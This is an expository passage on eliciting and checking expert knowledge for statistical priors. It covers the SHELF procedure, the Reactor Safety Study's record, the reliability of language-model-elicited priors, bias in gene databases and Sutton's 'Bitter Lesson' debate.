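A facilitator first teaches the experts about probability and lets them practise on a toy problem. The experts then declare their interests and share their evidence. Next, each expert privately gives a minimum and maximum for the quantity being estimated, then a median and the two quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability). Starting with the extremes is meant to stop them from staying too close to a best guess. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and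 shows the curves to the group, which discusses why they differ.

The experts may still disagree at this point, so the facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This way, nobody has to give up a personal view. The group agrees on a distribution, the facilitator explains what it implies in practice, and the group revises it if the implications look wrong.

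The SHELF procedure brings out the experts' reasons, which Cooke's scores don't reflect. But it has no built-in test of whether the group is right, and a forceful member can sway the others. Williams and colleagues used both methods to plan a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease, and included questions with known answers. Both methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best, though a single panel is weak evidence for preferring it in general.

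### The Reactor Safety Study

Calibration questions are about measurable things, so an expert who answers them well may still give poor estimates of events that have never happened. Nuclear power is one of the few fields where such estimates can be checked over the long run. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. Colson and Cooke describe it as the first attempt to standardise the use of expert judgement, and it revealed large differences between the experts.

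The team examined two American nuclear plants and used fault trees to combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. No large commercial reactor of the same type had yet melted down.

In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979, the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable. Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and the operators misjudged what was happening. The study had named small leaks and human error, which both contributed to this accident, as major sources of risk.

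The world's power reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, nearly 5,000 of them in the United States. The table compares the accidents since 1975 with the study's estimate.

| What to count | Expected number | Actual number | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents | 0.25 | 1 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima) | 1 | 3 | 8% |
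| Melted cores worldwide | 1 | 5 | 0.4% |

The last row makes the study look far too optimistic, partly because it counts the three melted cores at Fukushima as independent events, although one tsunami had knocked out the power for all three. Defenders of the study can also exclude Chernobyl, whose design was very different. The Fukushima reactors resembled one of the two plants in the study, but the danger from tsunamis depends on the site. Critics can add earlier partial meltdowns at smaller reactors. Operators also changed their plants and training after Three Mile Island, so there is no single accident rate to compare with the estimate. The US record makes a hundredfold error in either direction unlikely, but half a century of operation is still too little to show whether the study's estimate was right or several times too low.

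### Language models as experts

Assembling a panel of experts takes time, so researchers have started to ask language models for priors. Selby and colleagues showed that a model can supply usable numbers from a description of the problem alone. AutoElicit, a system that Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi presented in 2025, prompts a language model for the same prior in many wordings and combines the answers. Its developers reported much smaller errors than with uninformative priors. In a project to detect urinary infections in people with dementia, they estimated that it saved over six months of labelling.

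In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) used a stricter baseline than a prior without information, which is easy to beat. They gave models from Anthropic and Google a list of inputs, such as a home's floor area, and asked how strongly each affects the outcome. They then used the answers as the prior in a regression fitted to as few as 20 examples. The baseline was the best of several standard priors, which assume that an input has no effect unless the data suggest otherwise.

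On New York home sales from May and June 2026, which the models couldn't have seen in training, the model's prior cut the error by 5.8% with 20 sales and 2.2% with 50, but gave no advantage with 100. Zou and Liu then used a fixed rule to select 18 other problems. With 20 examples, the prior reduced the error on six of them by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and raised the error on four by 9% to 57%. Two of those four used artificial data that didn't match its description, so a human expert would probably have failed on them too.

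The models were better at judging the direction of an effect than its size. Zou and Liu created three problems from known formulas, such as the one for pressure loss in a pipe, and withheld the formulas from the model. The Google model got the direction of every real effect right and assigned exactly zero to every irrelevant input, but its estimates of effect size were inaccurate.

Asking more models, or asking the same one repeatedly, improved accuracy almost not at all. The errors of the two companies' models had correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one answer. If the correlation is 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error by about 2%, compared with 78% if the errors were independent. *LLM-Prior* (2025) proposes combining priors that several AI agents generate independently, but on this evidence the agents' errors may be far from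 independent.

Much of the shared error comes from failing to hold other variables fixed. For example, homes with more bedrooms cost more, mainly because they are larger, but among homes of the same size, an extra bedroom may add little to the price. The regression needs the effect at a fixed size, but the models tended to give the overall one. On Californian housing data, removing this mistake cut the correlation between models' errors from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. The errors stayed highly correlated in a test where Zou and Liu had drawn the true effects at random, so the models must share other sources of error too.

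Models that learn from similar text are also likely to share its prejudices and gaps. Zou and Liu warn that associations in fields such as housing can reflect past discrimination. If the dataset reflects the same discrimination, the model's prior will match it and so look trustworthy. A human expert who has read the same literature may have the same fault, but an analyst can at least look for experts with different backgrounds.

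Users also cannot rely on the models' own statements of uncertainty. Zou and Liu cite a test by Hobor and colleagues in which eleven language models gave 95% ranges that contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. In *CausalDS* (2026), which tests AI agents on data analysis, the 95% ranges from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra contained the true value 46% of the time. Cooke's remedy also works on models, but only slightly. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) weighted a panel of models by their answers to calibration questions. With 50 questions per subject, the panel's accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 86.8% for a rival weighting. With only five questions per subject, the panel was slightly less accurate than the rival.

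### Gaps and bias in curated knowledge

The facts in a database can themselves be sparse, absent or skewed, even though curators' checks make it look more reliable than an opinion. An entry on a rare disease may rest on five patients, and a disease that nobody has described yet has no entry.

Skew arises because scientists don't study all genes equally. In 2018, Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri found that databases describe some genes much more fully than others, and that researchers concentrate on the well-described genes instead of those with the strongest molecular evidence. In the same year, Stoeger and colleagues showed that a few chemical, physical and biological properties of a gene largely predict how many papers scientists publish about it, so part of the attention a gene gets reflects how easy it is to study.

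Suppose two genes are equally likely to cause seizures, and each paper on either gene has a one in 20 chance of reporting the link. If scientists have published 200 papers on one gene and ten on the other, the database will almost certainly link the first to seizures, but there is a 60% chance that it won't link the second. A diagnostic program that treats a missing link as evidence against a gene will then favour the better-studied one. If researchers follow up the program's suggestions, they will publish still more about that gene.

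### Checking knowledge against data

An analyst can ask how surprising the data would be if the expert were right, as with the engineer who expected one pump fault in 1,000 runs. Zou and Liu tried a simple rule of this kind, which accepts a language model's prior if the prior is at least as close to the estimates from the data as an assumption of no effect. The rule rejected most of the misleading priors, but on a dataset about air quality it accepted a harmful one every time. The effects in that dataset were so large that even a badly wrong prior was closer to the estimates than zero was.

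Another check is to remove the knowledge and run the system again, as DeepRare's developers did with its databases and search tools. When Zou and Liu hid the names of the inputs, the models returned priors close to zero, so the benefit had come from the names. When they attached the descriptions of the New York data to the wrong inputs, the model followed the false descriptions, and the error rose to 10% above that of a weak standard prior. An engineer can use the same test to find out whether a system uses the knowledge it receives.

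It is often safer to adjust the weight given to expert knowledge according to how well it predicted the data. Suppose an analyst gives the pump engineer's prior a weight of 80% and a flat prior (all rates equally plausible) a weight of 20%. The analyst then multiplies each weight by the probability that the prior gave to the observed data, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If ten faults appear in 500 runs, the engineer's weight drops to about 0.1% and the estimated fault rate is 2.2%. The engineer's prior alone would have given an estimate of 0.5%.

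On the external problems, Zou and Liu's version of this mixture did at most 7.5% worse than the best choice in hindsight, while their accept-or-reject rule did up to 13.9% worse. Using the data to choose the prior's width also helped, and in their main test it cut the harm from a misleading prior to about a quarter of what it had been.

But if the pump completes its 500 runs without a fault, the weight on the engineer's prior rises to 99.9%, because the flat prior predicted many more faults. The weight would probably rise as much even if the true rate were several times what the engineer believes. When there are no data on a condition, the weights stay where the analyst set them.

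### The case against built-in knowledge

Some researchers think that building in expert knowledge is a mistake in the long run. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that search and learning, general methods that make use of growing computing power, eventually win by a large margin. In his view, researchers who build in their own understanding of a problem see quick and satisfying gains, but their systems then stop improving and the built-in knowledge hinders further progress.

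The essay's examples are strong. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Programs that learned by playing against themselves later beat champions at Go. Statistical learning replaced rules about the vocal tract in speech recognition, and hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes in computer vision. The success of learned weather models looks like another example.

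The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year that people had merely moved their ingenuity elsewhere. For instance, engineers designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and people labelled the training images. Hansen and Quinon (2023), in *The importance of expert knowledge in big data and machine learning*, make a similar case against the journalist Chris Anderson's 2008 prediction that big data would bring the "end of theory". They discuss a network that classified skin lesions about as accurately as dermatologists. It learned from 129,450 images that dermatologists had labelled, and its developers needed a special way to handle the rarest types of lesion.

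Sutton could accept most of this. The dermatologists supplied the diagnoses, but the network found useful patterns without anyone specifying which colours or outlines to look for. In his essay, Sutton objects to building in human ways of reasoning about a problem, but he gives no reason to stop a system from looking up a disease in a database.

Sutton's best examples also come from games with exact rules. A computer can play millions of games of Go against itself, and the rules determine who won each one, so the program effectively has a perfect simulator. Computing power can't produce new patients with a rare disease in the same way, and a car can learn from a simulated flood only what is accurate in the simulator's design or training videos.

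In 2025, David Silver and Sutton proposed a way around the limits of existing data. They expect future AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience, by acting in the world and observing the results. An agent could fill many gaps this way, by trying what its records lack. The approach is much less attractive for events such as a reactor meltdown or a child running into the road, because the missing example is the accident engineers want to prevent.
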